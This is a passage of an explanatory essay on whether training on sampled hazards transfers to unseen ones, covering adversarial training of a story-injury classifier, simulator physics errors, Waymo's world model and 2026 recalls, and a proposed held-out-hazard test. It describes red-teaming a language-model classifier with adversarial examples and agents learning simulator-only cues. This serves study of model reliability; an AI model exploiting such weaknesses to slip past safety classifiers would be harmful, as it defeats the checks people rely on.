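Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, provide some evidence of transfer between different ways of finding failures. They trained a classifier to reject story continuations that injure a character, and they counted any injury it let through as a catastrophe. Training added three sets of examples that had fooled earlier versions:

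1. 1,492 that contractors wrote by hand,
2. 12,514 that a language model produced by paraphrasing those, and
3. 4,904 that contractors wrote with a tool that suggested word changes.

Each set increased the time needed to find new failures with the tool, even though the first two sets were made without it. After all three, the average time had risen from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

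The transfer was incomplete. Most examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so the remaining failures had probably been there from the start. When the researchers attacked the final classifier with different tactics from the contractors', they found more blatant injuries that it accepted. The team later suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples.

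Training made no visible difference on ordinary stories. All four versions missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a random test set. A classifier twice as reliable would have missed about one, so the test was too small to detect an improvement of that size.

Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to a very cautious threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. These rejections didn't noticeably reduce story quality because the program could generate another continuation. General caution does little harm when a system can try again, but a car that stopped for a quarter of harmless shadows would be unusable.

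### When the simulator's physics is wrong

Suppose a car is moving at 15 m/s when an obstacle appears 15 m ahead. If the simulated brakes slow it by 8 m/s every second, it stops after 14 m. If the brakes slow it by only 4 m/s every second on a real wet road, it would need 28 m to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s when the obstacle appeared would stop in 12.5 m, even on the wet road.

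Oversampling obstacles doesn't reveal an error in the simulated braking distance, because scenarios drawn from the natural and proposal distributions have the same simulated brakes. An agent that practises thousands of emergency stops may even learn to rely on that distance. If the reward favours speed, training pushes the agent towards the smallest margin that works in the simulator.

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) report a more hopeful result in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*. Their agent first practises in varied environments where failure is harmless, and learns a model that predicts what its actions might do and how uncertain those predictions are. In a new environment with unknown dynamics, it avoids actions that the model predicts could lead to a catastrophe. On driving, balancing, running and object-handling tasks, it failed less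 often and earned more reward than agents using other adaptation methods.

This is evidence that caution learned under varied physics can carry over to unfamiliar physics. It is weaker evidence that caution can carry over to new kinds of catastrophe, because the agent learned in the practice environments which states to avoid.

### Generated floods and real ones

An operator can also try to shrink Z by building a simulator that produces more kinds of hazard. Waymo (2026) describes a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a neural network that generates simulated scenes. The model learned from a very large collection of videos, so it can produce situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Engineers can describe a scene in words, and the model generates matching camera images and lidar data. The examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac.

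This makes it possible to simulate some hazards that were never simulated before, but a person or search procedure still has to specify them. A realistic picture of a flood doesn't guarantee that the simulated car floats or stalls correctly. The model also doesn't supply the natural probabilities of elephants or tornadoes that importance weights would require. Waymo's announcement doesn't report any effect on real driving.

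Two months later, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio drove into standing water and a creek swept it away. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) adds that crews had pulled another Waymo car from high water in the same city on 4 April. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the US road safety regulator found that Waymo's software could recognise floodwater and slow the car but still let the car drive into it on faster roads. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggests that Waymo had overcorrected for earlier versions that stopped in traffic for small puddles. If so, slowing down was a compromise between driving through puddles and stopping for floods. The reports don't say whether the software had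 trained on simulated floods, so the accident isn't a test of the world model.

More ordinary hazards also caused trouble. In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software reportedly couldn't recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). According to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November after some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Deployed systems can therefore mishandle even ordinary hazards like these, which engineers could easily have listed in advance.

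### Shared responses or simulator cues?

Training on sampled hazards may protect against others because many hazards call for the same few responses. A car that has learned to slow down when its view is blocked, keep its distance and leave itself an escape route should be safer around dangers it has never met. OnCue's hazard-trained car covered 18% less ground even with the hazard removed. That is a drawback in ordinary traffic, but it might help if something unexpected appeared.

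Importance weights can remove this extra caution, as they did for the delivery robot, which then saved about one point per trip by taking the shortcut. The safe route is still worth taking if an unsimulated hazard, also with a penalty of 100 points, affects at least 1% of shortcut trips and never affects the safe route. If the hazard is much rarer or equally common on both routes, the caution is wasted. An operator who worries about unknown hazards therefore has a reason to add caution deliberately, but can't work out how much to add by oversampling known hazards.

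Responses shared across hazards can also be wrong. Slowing down wasn't enough in the flood, and stopping is dangerous on a railway crossing or in the path of a wildfire.

The sceptical case is that the agent learns signs of danger that exist only in the simulator. Suppose the program that inserts a cyclist also leaves a slight blur in the image. The agent can learn to brake for the blur and still pass tests made with the same program. Importance weights don't help, because they change how much each episode counts but don't remove the blur.

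Reusing a limited set of scenarios creates a similar problem. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that reusing training environments changes the dynamics the agent effectively learns from, which affects its policy and how well that policy generalises. For example, if a blue van appears in only one training scenario and a child always runs out from behind it, an agent can learn to brake for blue vans.

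In systems that switch to a specialist in dangerous situations, like those of He et al., both the risk model and the specialist have to generalise to a new hazard. The risk model has to rate the hazard as dangerous, and the specialist then has to respond well. If the risk model gives floodwater a low score, for example, the system won't switch to the specialist.

### A test that holds out whole kinds of hazard

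To separate these explanations, researchers could build a simulator with, say, eight kinds of hazard and leave each one out of training in turn. For each omitted kind, they would train three agents with the same total amount of simulation:

1. one on ordinary conditions only,
2. one that also trains on the other seven kinds, and
3. one that also trains on all eight.

If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are their failure rates on the omitted kind, the share of the possible benefit that transfers is

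(F₁ − F₂) / (F₁ − F₃)

For example, failure rates of 40%, 30% and 10% would mean that a third of the benefit came from training on other hazards.

Two more comparisons would help explain the result. One would test a version of the first agent that drives as slowly as the second. The other would repeat the test in another simulator with different graphics and physics.

| Second agent's result on the omitted hazard | Likely explanation |
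|---|---|
| Fails less than the slowed agent in both simulators | It learned a response that transfers |
| Fails less than the first agent, but no less than the slowed one | It mainly learned to drive slowly |
| Fails less only in the training simulator | It relies on cues from that simulator |
| Fails as often as the first agent in both | Nothing useful transferred |

The test should include harmless lookalikes, such as puddles alongside floods, and at least one hazard for which slowing down is the wrong response. Otherwise an agent that brakes for everything would score well. The hazards left out of training also have to differ in kind from those included. Leaving out cyclists while training on pedestrians would mostly test new parameter values for a hazard already in training.

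The number of kinds of hazard tested matters more than the number of episodes. A million simulated floods can measure transfer to floods precisely, but they count as only one kind of hazard. Even if training transferred to all eight omitted kinds, the 95% upper limit on the share of kinds to which it doesn't transfer would be 31%. That limit also assumes that the eight are a random sample of the hazards the agent will meet in the real world, but they can't be, because researchers can only leave out hazards they have already thought of and simulated.
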